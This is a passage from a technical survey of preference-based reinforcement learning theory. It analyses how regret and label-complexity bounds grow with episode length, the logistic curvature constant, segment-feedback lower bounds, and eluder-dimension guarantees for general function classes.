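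Both new algorithms solve one-step problems, and treating each policy as an action does not extend either result to random multi-step environments. The win rate between two policies would then be an average of σ over pairs of trajectories, which generally does not follow the BTL model that Li and Yan assume. In the five-step environment with two states and two actions, their factor A² would also be about a million for deterministic Markov policies and 2¹³⁶⁴ for history-dependent ones.

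## How do the bounds grow with episode length and unknown dynamics?

In a multi-step problem, the range of scores usually grows with the episode. If each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, the scores of two H-step trajectories can differ by as much as H, and κ is then e^H + 2 + e^(−H). Longer episodes also lengthen the feature vectors. If the learner has to estimate the transition probabilities, small errors at each step add up over the episode. The effects of the features and the dynamics are polynomial in H, while the effect of κ is exponential.

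### The features and the flat curve

Summing features over the H steps of an episode can raise their norm from B′ to B′H. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead give each step its own block of d coordinates. The combined vector then has norm at most B′√H, but it has Hd coordinates. With the smallest regularisation their theorem allows, the number of labels is of order κ²H⁵d²/ε², ignoring factors that depend on the bounds on the per-step features and parameters.

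The factor H⁵ looks large, but κ soon exceeds it:

| Steps H | κ | How often the judge prefers the worst trajectory to the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 1 time in 3.7 |
| 5 | 150 | 1 time in 149 |
| 10 | 22,028 | 1 time in 22,027 |
| 20 | 485 million | 1 time in 485 million |

The last column shows what a large κ implies about the judge. If p is the probability of an error on the most lopsided pair, κ equals 1/(p(1 − p)). For 20-step episodes, the model's judge therefore almost never makes a mistake when comparing a perfect run with a complete failure.

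Some of the growth in κ can come from loose norm bounds. Take the five-step environment with two states and two actions, and use the indicator features described earlier. Then B = √5, and w* has 20 entries between 0 and 1, so W = √20. The range 2BW is 20, which gives κ = 485 million, although no two trajectories differ by more than 5 and the true value is 150. Zhan and colleagues avoid this by limiting the trajectory rewards directly. They assume that no trajectory earns more than r_max in total, and they define κ over score differences up to r_max. (Their printed formula has e^(2r_max), but the definition gives e^(r_max).)

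### Why dividing the rewards by H does not help

A paper that sets r_max to 1 has κ = 5.1 for every horizon, so the exponential factor is a constant. Setting r_max to 1 is reasonable for some tasks. For example, if the only reward is 1 for finishing the task, the total is at most 1 however long the episode lasts.

If every step earns a reward, however, setting the maximum total to 1 changes the modeled judge as well as the units. In a 20-step problem, dividing all scores by 20 replaces the nearly perfect judge with one who prefers the perfect run to the complete failure only 73% of the time. Describing the original judge with the smaller scores requires multiplying them by 20 inside the link function, which brings κ back to 485 million.

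The exponential growth depends on the judge giving each step as much weight in a long episode as in a short one. If the judge instead prefers the worst trajectory to the best 1 time in 149 at every horizon, the score range is always 5 and κ is always 150, but each step counts for only 5/H. In a 20-step episode, one unit of per-step reward then adds 0.25 to the score, so a given score regret represents four times as much lost reward as it would if that unit added 1. The judge's contribution to the bound therefore grows with episode length as H/5 instead of exponentially.

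### Estimating the environment

In the version of LPbRL described earlier, the learner knows the transition probabilities. Pacchiano and colleagues also give a version in which the learner must estimate them. Let N_t(s,a) be the number of times the learner has taken action a in state s before episode t. The learner uses the observed frequencies of the next states as an empirical model and computes each policy's expected features φ̂_t(π) in that model.

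The error bound for these estimates comes from Chatterji and colleagues' 2021 paper on once-per-episode verdicts. Consider one policy and one score function with values between −η and η. To compare its expected score in the true and the empirical environment, replace the true transition probabilities by the estimated ones, one step at a time. Each replacement changes the expected score by an amount of order η/√N_t(s,a), since it averages the expected final score over slightly wrong probabilities for the next state. The proof adds up a bonus for each step,

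ξ_t(s,a) = min( 2η, 4η√(U/N_t(s,a)) ), where U = H log(|S||A|) + log(6 log N_t(s,a)/δ).

B̂_t(π) is the expected total of these bonuses over the first H − 1 steps when policy π runs in the empirical model. With probability at least 1 − δ, it bounds the error in the policy's expected score. The term H log(|S||A|) is the logarithm of the number of possible histories, which matter because the score can depend on the whole trajectory.

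These margins shrink slowly. In the five-step environment with scores up to 5 and δ = 0.05, 10,000 visits to every state-action pair still leave a bonus of 0.75 per step, or 3.0 for the whole episode. Reducing the total to 0.1 takes about nine million visits to each pair.

The algorithm changes in three places.

1. **Keeping policies.** It keeps a policy π if, for every rival π′, ⟨φ̂_t(π) − φ̂_t(π′), w_t^L⟩ + γ_t‖φ̂_t(π) − φ̂_t(π′)‖_{Ṽ_t⁻¹} + B̂_t(π) + B̂_t(π′) ≥ 0. The matrix Ṽ_t replaces V̄_t and uses the estimated features.
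2. **Choosing a pair.** Among these policies, it runs the pair with the largest value of γ_t‖φ̂_t(π¹) − φ̂_t(π²)‖_{Ṽ_t⁻¹} + 2B̂_t(π¹) + 2B̂_t(π²).
3. **Widening the radius.** It adds a term to γ_t for the errors in the features it used in earlier episodes.

The two bonuses in the first rule keep a policy in the set when it looks poor only because the learner has rarely visited the states it leads to. The second rule can favour two similar policies that both lead to unfamiliar states. The preference label for such a pair may give little information about w*, but the learner still observes every transition and improves its model of the environment.

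The extra term in γ_t is twice the square root of the sum of the squared bonuses of all past policies. Each squared per-step bonus is proportional to 1/N_t(s,a), and the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N grows like log N. The extra term therefore grows very slowly with the number of episodes.

### Covering policies that remember the past

The error bound B̂_t(π) holds for a policy fixed in advance, but the learner searches through all policies using the same data. Pacchiano and colleagues account for this by dividing δ by |A|^|S|, the number of deterministic policies that look only at the current state. This number is 4 in the five-step environment, but the class they compare against contains 2⁶⁸² deterministic history-dependent policies. Dividing δ by 2⁶⁸², the correct number, would add 473 to U. This addition would grow exponentially with H because the number of histories does.

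Chatterji and colleagues also give a covering argument that avoids counting policies. At a given state-action pair, a policy's later choices affect the error only through |S| numbers, the expected final score after each possible next state. These numbers lie between −η and η, so a grid of about (4ηH/ε)^|S| points approximates them for every policy, including those with memory. The logarithm of the grid's size is |S| log(4ηH/ε), or about 18 in the five-step environment with η = 5 and ε = 0.01.

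Pacchiano and colleagues use this cover when they add up the bonuses at the end of the proof, but not when they define the algorithm's bonuses. Using it in both places closes the gap. This doesn't change the order of their final bound, which already includes the cover's contribution.

### The regret bound term by term

Their theorem for unknown dynamics bounds the regret by the following sum, up to logarithmic factors:

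κd√T + H²√(|S||A|dT) + H^(3/2)|S|√(|A|dT).

The term κd√T comes from learning from the labels and is the same as with known dynamics. The other two terms come from estimating the environment. The term with H² comes from the part of U that counts histories, and the one with |S| comes from the cover. In the formal version of the theorem, both also contain a factor BW, which is omitted from the simplified version. If the largest score is proportional to H, this factor adds another power of H.

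One step in the proof contributes a factor of H. The learner computes its bonuses in the empirical model, but the proof requires their expected size in the true environment. The proof therefore treats the total bonus as another trajectory score and applies the error bound again. This total can be as large as 2ηH, so 2ηH replaces η in the second application.

In the five-step environment with indicator features, the three coefficients of √T are about 3,000, 1,100 and 700, ignoring constants and logarithms. These figures use the largest score, H, in place of BW, and the value of κ for the true score range. With ten steps, the coefficients are about 881,000, 12,600 and 5,700. The first coefficient, which comes from learning from the judge, grows by a factor of almost 300, while the other two, which come from learning the environment, grow by a factor of about ten.

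The proof supports the theorem's bound, but the paper's abstract gives a different expression, (√d + H² + |S|)√(dT) + √(|S||A|TH). Apart from the missing κ, the main difference is that the abstract's H² term lacks the factor √(|S||A|), which is about 32 with 100 states and ten actions.

An algorithm can learn the environment without using labels. LPbRL requests a label in every episode, so by Zhan and colleagues' calculation it needs on the order of (|S|²|A|d + κ²d²)/ε² labels, ignoring H and the norm bounds. Their algorithm explores the environment before requesting any labels, which removes the first term from the label count.

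### Absolute verdicts on long episodes

The upper bounds do not show whether the exponential growth is unavoidable. The known lower bounds apply to absolute feedback, where the learner runs one policy and receives a rating of the result.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (2021), Efroni, Merlis and Mannor studied a learner that sees a noisy total reward at the end of each episode. In Chatterji and colleagues' setting, the learner sees a yes-or-no verdict, which is a success with probability σ(s(τ)), and tries to maximise that probability. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025), Du, Winnicki and colleagues keep the yes-or-no verdict, but the learner maximises the total reward, so policies without memory are enough and ordinary planning methods work.

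Du and colleagues also divide each episode into m equal segments and give the learner feedback at the end of each one. With m = 1 this is trajectory feedback, and with m = H it is feedback on every step. Per-step rewards lie between −r_max and r_max, so a segment's score is at most Hr_max/m in absolute value.

With numerical feedback, the number of segments m has little effect on regret. When the dynamics are known, Du and colleagues prove regret of order |S||A|√(HK) over K episodes, up to logarithmic factors, for every m. This improves on Efroni and colleagues' bound by a factor of √H. A larger m gives more observations, but each covers fewer steps, and the two effects cancel when estimating an episode's total reward. Having to work out which steps earned the reward therefore does not by itself make regret exponential in H.

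Yes-or-no feedback behaves differently. Du and colleagues construct an environment in which the first action determines the rewards for the rest of the episode. The right action leads to a state that gives a reward of r_max at every remaining step, and any other action leads to a state that gives (1 − ε)r_max. Both outcomes are good, so nearly every answer is yes.

Suppose H = 20, r_max = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, so an episode scores 10 after the right action and 9 after a wrong one. The table shows how many episodes of each action the learner needs before the difference in the rates of yes verdicts is twice its standard error.

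| Verdicts per episode | Scores of one segment | Rates of "yes" | Episodes per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 and 9 | 99.995% and 99.988% | 111,000 |
| 2 | 5 and 4.5 | 99.3% and 98.9% | 1,900 |
| 4 | 2.5 and 2.25 | 92.4% and 90.5% | 410 |
| 10 | 1 and 0.9 | 73.1% and 71.1% | 400 |
| 20 | 0.5 and 0.45 | 62.2% and 61.1% | 680 |

The first few divisions help a lot because they move the scores off the flat part of the curve. In this example, dividing beyond about ten segments makes things worse because the curve can hardly get any steeper, while each verdict covers a smaller part of the difference and is still as noisy as a coin flip.

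### The lower bounds

Du and colleagues prove that for any constant c between 0 and 1/2, and for large enough K, every algorithm has regret of at least the order of

e^((1/2 − c)Hr_max/m) √(|S||A|mK)

in environments of this kind. The number of episodes after which the bound applies is itself exponential in Hr_max/m.

The proof measures how much the distribution of the verdicts changes when the right action changes. This change is about m times the slope of σ at the segment's score, times the square of the score difference. The slope is about e^(−Hr_max/m), so an algorithm can reliably detect a score difference only if it is at least of order e^(Hr_max/2m)/√K. The constant c appears because the worse trajectory lies slightly further down the curve, where the slope is steeper.

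Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, remove c and extend the result to linear MDPs, in which the rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in d known features. In their environment, the next state is random and doesn't depend on the action. An action is a list of d − 1 signs, and the reward is slightly below r_max for each sign that doesn't match a hidden list. They make the difference so small that every segment scores within 1/2 of the maximum, and over that range the slope changes by less than a factor of 2. The lower bound, for r_max of at least 1/2 and large K, is of order

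e^(Hr_max/2m) d√(mK).

Algorithms in both papers achieve the same exponent. They fit w* by logistic regression, add random noise to the estimate in the directions where it is uncertain, and run the best policy for the noisy estimate. Their regret bounds contain e^(Hr_max/2m), which is essentially √κ for one segment. The polynomial factors don't match the lower bounds. Du and colleagues' upper bound grows with |S|³|A|³ and H² in addition to the exponential. In both papers, unknown dynamics add terms without an exponential, as in LPbRL.

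The simulations support the direction of the effect more than its rate. Du and colleagues ran 30,000 episodes of 100 steps with r_max = 0.5, and the regret fell rapidly as m rose. Between m = 1 and m = 20, the exponential factor in the bound falls from 72 billion to 3.5. But the total rewards of two episodes differ by at most 100, so regret over all 30,000 episodes cannot exceed three million, which is too small a range to show growth at the predicted rate.

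Liu and colleagues used 24-step episodes with r_max = 0.1, so a whole episode scores at most 2.4. Regret again fell substantially as m rose from 1 to 24. The exponential factor falls only from 3.3 to 1.05 over that range, so the runs never reached the flat part of the curve.

Liu and colleagues also let the learner choose the segments after seeing the trajectory. In their regret bound, a segment of length ℓ contributes e^(ℓr_max) + 2 + e^(−ℓr_max) to a sum under a square root. This term is convex in ℓ, so for a given number of segments, equal lengths minimise the sum. With H = 20 and r_max = 0.5, four segments of five steps contribute 57 in total, whereas one segment of 14 steps and three of two steps contribute 1,114. Equal division also had the lowest regret in their simulations with four and six segments.

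### Do the lower bounds apply to comparisons?

An absolute verdict has the same distribution as a comparison with a trajectory that scores 0, so the lower bounds also apply to learners that always compare against a poor opponent. To show this, we can add an action to Du and colleagues' environment that leads to zero reward at every step, and use the policy that takes it as the fixed opponent. Each label then gives exactly the same information as one verdict on a whole episode, so the lower bound for m = 1 applies to the score regret of the learner's own policy.

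This is consistent with Shi and colleagues' guarantee, which concerns the probability of beating the reference policy. Choosing the trajectory with score 9 instead of the one with score 10 lowers that probability by less than 0.01 percentage points.

A learner that can choose both policies avoids the problem in these environments by comparing the two good trajectories directly. At the same threshold of two standard errors, 15 comparisons distinguish them, while absolute verdicts require 111,000 episodes for each action. Both lower-bound constructions put every trajectory near the top of the score range, and comparing two trajectories cancels the part of the score they share.

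Random transitions don't necessarily bring back the exponential factor. Suppose a choice matters only after a lucky event that has probability q and adds a large amount to the score. After the event, the right choice adds another g, with g at most 1. Most comparisons are uninformative because either luck decides them or neither trajectory contains the event. Both trajectories contain the event with probability q², and the learner can recognise these pairs because it sees the states. It needs on the order of 1/g² such pairs, which takes on the order of 1/(qg)² episodes. Since a wrong choice lowers the expected score by ε = qg, this is the usual 1/ε², regardless of how much the lucky event adds to the score.

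An exponential lower bound for freely chosen comparisons would need an environment where nearly every pair of trajectories that could reveal the right choice is lopsided, and neither of the segment papers constructs one. So for random environments, a gap remains between upper bounds that are exponential in the score range and lower bounds that apply only to a restricted kind of feedback.

### Comparing single actions

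Zhan and colleagues avoid long trajectories by asking the judge to compare two actions in a single state. The judge prefers a₁ to a₀ with probability σ(A*(s,a₁) − A*(s,a₀)), where A* is the optimal policy's advantage function. A*(s,a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, minus the expected total reward from acting optimally in s as well. It is 0 for the best action and never positive.

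The relevant score range is now B_adv, the largest absolute value of the advantage. It is never larger than r_max, the limit on a whole trajectory's reward, and it can be much smaller when mistakes are easy to correct. Suppose a vehicle receives a reward of 1 for each of 20 steps on its route, and any wrong turn takes it off the route for two steps. The total rewards of two trajectories can differ by 20, but the values of two actions differ by at most 2. As a result, κ_adv, the value of κ for this smaller range, is 9.5 instead of 485 million.

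The algorithm collects labels separately for each step of the episode. It chooses policies that lead to states where the difference between two actions' features is still uncertain, fits the advantage function to the labels by logistic regression, and then picks the action with the highest estimated advantage in every state. With the smallest allowed regularisation, the total number of labels is of order κ_adv²H³d²/ε², again apart from the norm bounds. For whole trajectories, it was of order κ²H⁵d²/ε².

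The benefit disappears when a single mistake can ruin the episode. If a wrong turn on the first step takes the vehicle off a cliff, B_adv is 20 and κ_adv is as large as κ. This is again a worst-case constant, since a judge would easily recognise such an action as bad.

The method also requires the judge to know more, because comparing two actions by their advantages depends on how the episode would continue under the best possible policy. A strong chess player can often judge this for two moves, but an observer watching an unfamiliar robot may not be able to. A judge who imagines the agent continuing with its present skill may prefer a different action. For example, a narrow shortcut can be the best route for an expert driver but the worst for a beginner. The theorem also assumes that the advantage function is linear in known features. Linear rewards alone do not guarantee this, because advantages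 also depend on the environment's dynamics.

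## Do the guarantees extend to general function classes?

Most of the bounds so far assume known features in which the score, or the advantage, is linear. Often no such features are available, for example when the reward model is a neural network or a list of candidate rules with no features in common. The learner can still keep a confidence set of the functions that fit the labels, but the proofs need a replacement for the number of features d. In the linear case, d determined the radius of the confidence set and, through the determinant argument, limited how often the learner could run a very uncertain pair. For general classes, the covering number determines the radius, and the eluder dimension limits how often the learner can run such a pair.

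### Counting functions and counting surprises

The ε-covering number of a class is the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class is within ε of one of them at every input. For example, ten functions cover the class f(x) = wx, with w and x between 0 and 1, at ε = 0.05. They have w = 0.05, 0.15, and so on up to 0.95. With d parameters instead of one, the covering number grows exponentially in d, so its logarithm is roughly proportional to d. The radius depends on the logarithm because we divide δ by N to make a guarantee hold for N functions at once.

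Russo and Van Roy introduced the eluder dimension in 2013. Fix a scale α. An input x is α-independent of earlier inputs x₁, …, x_n if some pair of functions f and g in the class nearly agree on the earlier inputs,

√( Σ (f(x_i) − g(x_i))² ) ≤ α,

but differ by more than α at x. A learner who has fitted the earlier data to this accuracy can still be wrong about x. The eluder dimension at scale α is the length of the longest sequence in which every input is α′-independent of the inputs before it, for a single α′ of at least α.

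The eluder dimension can be much larger than the logarithm of the covering number. Suppose there are 100 trajectories, at most one of them scores 1, and the rest score 0. There are 101 possible score functions, so the logarithm of the covering number is at most about 4.6. The eluder dimension at small scales is 100, because a learner who has seen 99 trajectories score 0 still cannot predict the score of the last one.

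For linear functions of d features, the eluder dimension is of order d log(1/α) when the norms are bounded. With one feature, a new input x is surprising only if its square exceeds the sum of the squares of all earlier inputs, so surprising inputs must keep growing in magnitude. If |w| ≤ 5, |x| ≤ 1 and α = 0.01, at most 21 inputs can be surprising.

Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, asked whether every class with a small eluder dimension can be written as an increasing function of a linear score with few features. Parities are a counterexample. For example, a judge might have a hidden list of some of 20 yes-or-no features and score a trajectory only by whether it has an even or an odd number of the listed features. There are about a million possible lists, but the eluder dimension is at most 20, because a trajectory counts toward it only if its pattern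 of features is not a sum, modulo 2, of earlier patterns. Writing this class in the linear form takes at least 1,023 features. Guarantees based on the eluder dimension therefore cover classes that the linear analysis handles badly, but for some others, such as single ReLU neurons, the dimension is exponential in the number of inputs.

### Preference-based Optimistic Planning

*Human-in-the-loop*, the 2022 paper by Chen and colleagues that defines wins by averaging over trajectories, gives an algorithm for general classes called Preference-based Optimistic Planning (PbOP). It models the judge with a preference function p(τ₁, τ₂), the probability that the judge prefers τ₁ to τ₂, instead of with hidden scores. The learner knows a class of preference functions that contains p and a class of transition models that contains the true one. Every function f in the preference class satisfies f(τ₁,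 τ₂) + f(τ₂, τ₁) = 1. In episode t, the learner does the following.

1. **Fit the preferences.** It finds the function p̂_t in the class with the smallest squared error on past labels, Σ_{ℓ<t} (p(τ_ℓ¹, τ_ℓ²) − o_ℓ)².
2. **Keep the functions close to the fit.** The confidence set contains every p with Σ_{ℓ<t} (p(τ_ℓ¹, τ_ℓ²) − p̂_t(τ_ℓ¹, τ_ℓ²))² ≤ β. Here β = 8 log(2TN/δ), and N is the covering number at scale 1/T.
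3. **Measure the disagreement.** The width b_t(τ₁, τ₂) is the largest difference between the predictions of two functions in the set.
4. **Treat the transitions in the same way.** This gives an estimated environment and a width c_t(s, a) for each state-action pair. The width c_t(τ) of a trajectory is the sum over its steps.
5. **Keep the near-optimal policies.** A policy π stays if, for every rival π′, the expected value of p̂_t(τ, τ′) + b_t(τ, τ′) + c_t(τ) + c_t(τ′) is at least 1/2. The expectation is over trajectories τ of π and τ′ of π′ in the estimated environment.
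6. **Run the most uncertain pair.** Among the remaining policies, the learner picks the two with the largest expected value of b_t(τ₁, τ₂) + c_t(τ₁) + c_t(τ₂).

The last two steps follow LPbRL, with win probabilities in place of score differences. The fourth step needs more care. When there are many states, a learner cannot estimate the probability of every next state by counting. A common alternative, value-targeted regression, fits a transition model by how well it predicts V(s′), the value of the next state under some function V. In ordinary reinforcement learning, V is the learner's current estimate of future reward, but here the learner has no rewards to compute that estimate from.

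For each state-action pair, PbOP instead uses the worst-case V, the function with values between 0 and 1 on which two models in the transition set disagree most. If one model gives probability 0.7 to reaching state x and another gives 0.4, with state y as the only alternative, this V is 1 at x and 0 at y. The width is then 0.3, and the learner also uses this V as the regression target for that visit.

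The radius is conservative even for the simplest possible class, in which a single pair of trajectories has an unknown win probability between 0 and 1. For T = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, β is about 208, and the confidence set's width falls below 0.1 only after about 83,000 comparisons. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for a sample size fixed in advance reaches that width after fewer than 400.

### The regret bound

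Let d_pref and d_trans be the eluder dimensions of the two classes, and N_pref and N_trans their covering numbers, all at scale 1/T. Chen and colleagues bound the regret, with high probability, by order

√( d_pref · T · log(N_pref/δ) ) + √( d_trans · H · T · log(N_trans/δ) ),

up to further logarithmic factors. The number of states and actions doesn't appear, so the bound can be useful even when the state space is too large to enumerate.

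Most of the proof repeats the argument for LPbRL. The best policy stays in the set, and either played policy loses to it by at most twice the uncertainty of the played pair. The proof that this uncertainty cannot stay large is different. It relies on a lemma of Russo and Van Roy that *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) presents as a generic way to bound confidence widths.

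Suppose the width of the pair in some episode exceeds α, so that two functions in the confidence set differ by more than α on that pair. Both are close to the fit, so their squared differences on past pairs sum to at most 4β. Suppose also that the past pairs contain K disjoint groups, each with the property that any two functions whose squared differences on the group sum to at most α² differ by at most α on the new pair. Our two functions differ by more than α there, so their squared differences on each group sum to more than α², and K is less than 4β/α². By a counting argument, widths above α then occur at most about d(4β/α² + 1) times, where d is the eluder dimension. Summing over all scales gives a total width of order √(dβT).

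One step of the published proof needs a repair. PbOP computes expected widths in the estimated environment, but the lemma sums widths along trajectories from the real environment, and the proof treats the two as interchangeable. Capping the expected remaining transition width at 1 at each step of the planning calculation fixes this and changes only the constants.

Later work keeps the same general structure. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023) combines the eluder dimension with the bracketing number, which is similar to the covering number but stricter, since every function must lie between two nearby ones.

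### Wins against one policy, not scores

The regret in this theorem adds up the margins by which a policy π* beats the two policies played, so it is twice the preference regret defined earlier, with wins averaged over trajectories. Chen and colleagues assume that some policy wins at least half the time against every other. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, point out that this always holds if randomised policies are allowed. A game in which two players each choose a policy and the judge picks the winner is symmetric, so by the minimax theorem some random mixture of policies wins at least half the time against any policy. A randomised policy with memory can reproduce this mixture, and such a policy is called a von Neumann winner.

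When preferences form cycles, low regret against π* is a weaker guarantee than it seems. In the earlier example of three policies that beat each other in a cycle, each policy ties with the equal mixture, so a learner that always plays the first policy has zero regret even though the third beats it 5/9 of the time. PbOP does better than this measure requires, because its fifth step drops the first policy once the learner is confident enough that the third beats it.

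The theorem also does not bound score regret. In the earlier example, policy A always scores 0, while policy B has an expected score of 1.6 but wins only 38% of comparisons. PbOP would settle on A and incur score regret of 1.6 per episode. More data would not help, because a general preference function does not include a link function, and without one the labels may not determine which policy has the higher expected score.

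Wang and colleagues construct an example with three final states. The judge prefers the first to the second 70% of the time, the second to the third 80% of the time, and the first to the third 90.3% of the time. The BTL model fits these preferences with scores of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A different link function fits them equally well with scores of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. Suppose one policy reaches the first state with probability 0.61 and the third otherwise, while another always reaches the second. The second policy's expected score is 0 under both links. The first policy's is −0.024 under the BTL model and 0.005 under the other link, so which policy is better depends on the link. (The printed version swaps 0.61 and 0.39, which makes the second policy better in both cases.) PbOP would choose the first policy under either link, because it wins 50.5% of comparisons with the second.

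### The curvature constant is still there

For the logistic model, κ enters the theorem's bound only through the eluder dimension. Chen and colleagues consider preference functions that apply an increasing link to a linear function of d features. This class has eluder dimension at most of order dr², up to logarithmic factors, where r is the ratio of the link's largest slope to its smallest. For the logistic function, r = κ/4.

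This is because data from the flat part of the curve give little information about the steep part. Changing the parameter can change predictions on the steep part κ/4 times as much as on the flat part. Because the definition adds up squared differences, it can take about (κ/4)² comparisons on the flat part to rule out one surprise on the steep part. With score differences of up to 5, this factor is about 1,400, so ten features count as about 14,000 in the bound.

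The logarithm of the covering number is of order d and brings in no power of κ. Multiplying the two quantities under the square root gives

√( dκ² · d · T ) = κd√T,

the same order as the bound of Pacchiano and colleagues. If the environment is deterministic, PbOP's bound is actually the weaker of the two. A gap in score is always at least four times the corresponding winning margin, so a bound of κd√T on score regret already implies one of that order on preference regret.

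Li and colleagues noted in 2021 that nobody knew whether the factor r² was necessary. In *Eluder dimension*, Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026) proved that some exponential growth is unavoidable. Their version of the eluder dimension, suited to logistic regression, adds up excess prediction losses instead of squared differences. For scores between −S and S and at least S + 1 features, their lower bound contains an exponential whose exponent approaches S/40 as S grows. Because the constants are small, the bound exceeds the number of features only when S is above about 290. The exponential can't be removed from this dimension for all S, but the bound doesn't determine how large the factor must be for a range of 5 or 10.

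Bakhtiari and colleagues also avoid the problem by localising the eluder dimension, counting only surprises below a small threshold. Functions that differ from the truth by so little have nearly the right slope everywhere, so the class behaves like a linear one and the localised dimension is of order d, up to logarithms. Larger surprises can occur only a limited number of times, and the regret bound counts them in a separate term that contains e^S but grows only logarithmically with T. The algorithm needs no extra phase because the threshold appears only in the proof. These results are for numerical costs, in one-step problems and in episodes where the learner sees the cost of each step. Extending them to comparisons of whole trajectories would require a new argument.

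The κ-free bound requires the preference probability itself to be linear in known features of the two trajectories. Such a linear model approximates the logistic model only when score differences are small. The tangent to the logistic curve at 0 gives a win probability of 0.75 for a difference of 1, close to the true 0.73. For a difference of 3 it gives 1.25, which is not a valid probability.

### How close the linear bound is to optimal

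For the linear case, Chen and colleagues also assume a linear mixture model of the environment, in which the probability of each next state is the inner product of m known features and an unknown vector. If the preference function has d features, PbOP's regret is of order

m√(HT) + d√T, up to logarithmic factors.

They prove that no algorithm can do better than order (m + d)√T on every problem of this kind. The proof converts verdicts into comparisons. Suppose a learner receives only a verdict of success or failure after each episode, as in the setting of Chatterji and colleagues, but has an algorithm that needs comparisons. It can run the algorithm's two policies in separate episodes and look at both verdicts. If only one trajectory succeeded, the learner reports that trajectory as the winner, and otherwise it flips a coin. When the trajectories succeed with probabilities g₁ and g₂, the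 first one wins with probability

g₁(1 − g₂) + ½[ g₁g₂ + (1 − g₁)(1 − g₂) ] = (1 + g₁ − g₂)/2.

If two trajectories have success probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the first wins the comparison with probability 0.6. The comparison algorithm therefore receives comparisons from a valid linear preference function, and the difference in success probability is exactly twice the amount by which the winning probability exceeds 0.5. If the comparison algorithm had very low regret, the learner with verdicts would too, so any lower bound for verdicts also applies to comparisons.

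The regret lower bound for verdicts combines two known results. If the success probability is a sum of per-step rewards, the problem is at least as hard as ordinary reinforcement learning with those rewards visible, where regret is at least of order m√T. If each trajectory is an option in a linear bandit, regret is at least of order d√T.

The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of √H in the transition term. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the upper bound is the loose one. Their concentration inequality allows for the largest possible noise at every step. But when an episode's total reward is at most 1, the variances of the steps' contributions add up to at most a constant, which Bernstein-type inequalities can exploit. The lower bound does not address dependence on κ, because its hard cases have linear preferences.

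### Comparing more than two trajectories

Chen and colleagues extend the protocol to n policies per episode, with a label for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of trajectories. The algorithm, PbOP+, keeps near-optimal policies as before and runs the n of them with the largest total pairwise uncertainty. Its regret, now summed over all n policies, is of order

√( d_trans · H · n · T · log(N_trans/δ) ) + √( d_pref · T · log(N_pref/δ) ).

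A fair comparison fixes the total number of trajectories, so an algorithm that runs n at a time has proportionally fewer episodes. The preference term is then smaller than PbOP's by a factor of order √n, because the same trajectories yield more labels. Ten trajectories give 45 labels when every pair is compared, but only 5 when they are split into separate pairs. The transition term stays the same because each trajectory reveals the same transitions however many labels it receives. Shi and colleagues find the same limit in their bound for general classes when several judges label each pair, since additional judges don't reduce the part of the bound that comes from learning the transitions.

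The gain is per trajectory, not per label, so grouping helps little when the judge's time is the main constraint. In the order of the bound, 45 labels from one group of ten trajectories are worth about as much as labels from 45 separate pairs. The analysis also treats the labels within a group as independent. If three trajectories are equally good, independent labels form a cycle a quarter of the time, but a person who ranks the three never produces one. Chen and colleagues leave rankings as an open problem.

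Wang and colleagues treat rankings with the Plackett–Luce model, a standard extension of BTL to more than two options. Under this model, comparisons between disjoint pairs in one ranking are independent, so ranking a list with many copies of the same two trajectories gives many independent labels at once. They suspect that this benefit is an artefact of the model, because a person is unlikely to judge each copy independently.

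### Rewards known only up to a constant

Bounding score regret for a general class requires bringing back the scores and a known link. Wang and colleagues do this with P-OMLE, an algorithm that keeps every reward function and transition model whose log-likelihood is close to the maximum. It runs the policy with the largest optimistic lead over one fixed trajectory and then compares the result with that trajectory. As with a reference policy, ordinary optimism is enough, and the regret counts only the learner's own policy. Besides the cost of learning the transitions, the regret is of order

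Hκ√( d_shift · T · log(|R|T/δ) ),

where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions.

d_shift is the eluder dimension of the class of all functions r + c, with r in the original class and c between −H and 0. The proof needs this larger class because comparisons determine a reward function only up to an added constant. For linear rewards, the constant acts as one more feature that always equals 1, which only increases d to d + 1.

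For general classes, Wang and colleagues prove that if the original class has eluder dimension D at scale ε/2, the shifted class has dimension at most of order H·D^(3/2)/ε at scale ε. The proof divides the range of constants into short intervals. In a long sequence of surprises for the shifted class, many must use constants from the same interval. Up to a small error, those are also surprises for the original class, so there can be at most order D of them. The error accumulates over the sequence, so the intervals must be about ε/√D long, which leads to the exponent 3/2.

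The extra 1/ε could weaken the guarantee. P-OMLE's bound uses the scale 1/√T, at which d_shift may be as large as order H·D^(3/2)·√T. If it is that large, the regret bound grows like T^(3/4) instead of √T, even if D stays fixed, and the number of labels needed for a policy within ε of the best grows like 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε².

The shift can make a problem much harder. For example, suppose there are 100 trajectories and 100 candidate reward functions. Function i gives every trajectory a score of i, except that trajectory i gets an extra 0.1. A learner that sees scores can identify the function from a single trajectory, but a learner that sees only comparisons knows only that one trajectory is slightly better than the others, and has to search for it. The eluder dimension of the original class is at most 2 at every scale, while that of the shifted class is at least 99 at scales below 0.1.

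*OPRIDE* (2026), which studies learners that choose their comparisons from an existing dataset, instead assumes a finite eluder dimension for the differences r(τ₁) − r(τ₂), where the constant cancels. In the example, this dimension is still at least 98, so using differences removes the constant but not the need to search. The eluder dimension is only 2 before taking differences, so the example also disproves the claim by Kausik and colleagues that taking differences increases it at most ninefold.

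## When do the general guarantees fail, and which assumptions restore them?

PbOP's regret bound depends on the eluder dimension of a class of functions of whole trajectories. A designer is more likely to know something about the reward of a single step, for example that it depends in a simple way on a few features. If each step's reward is linear in known features, the trajectory's total reward is linear in the sums of those features, so this knowledge carries over to the whole trajectory. For nonlinear rewards it may not, because two reward functions that are each easy to learn can have a sum that is almost impossible to learn.

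### Two easy rewards with a hard sum

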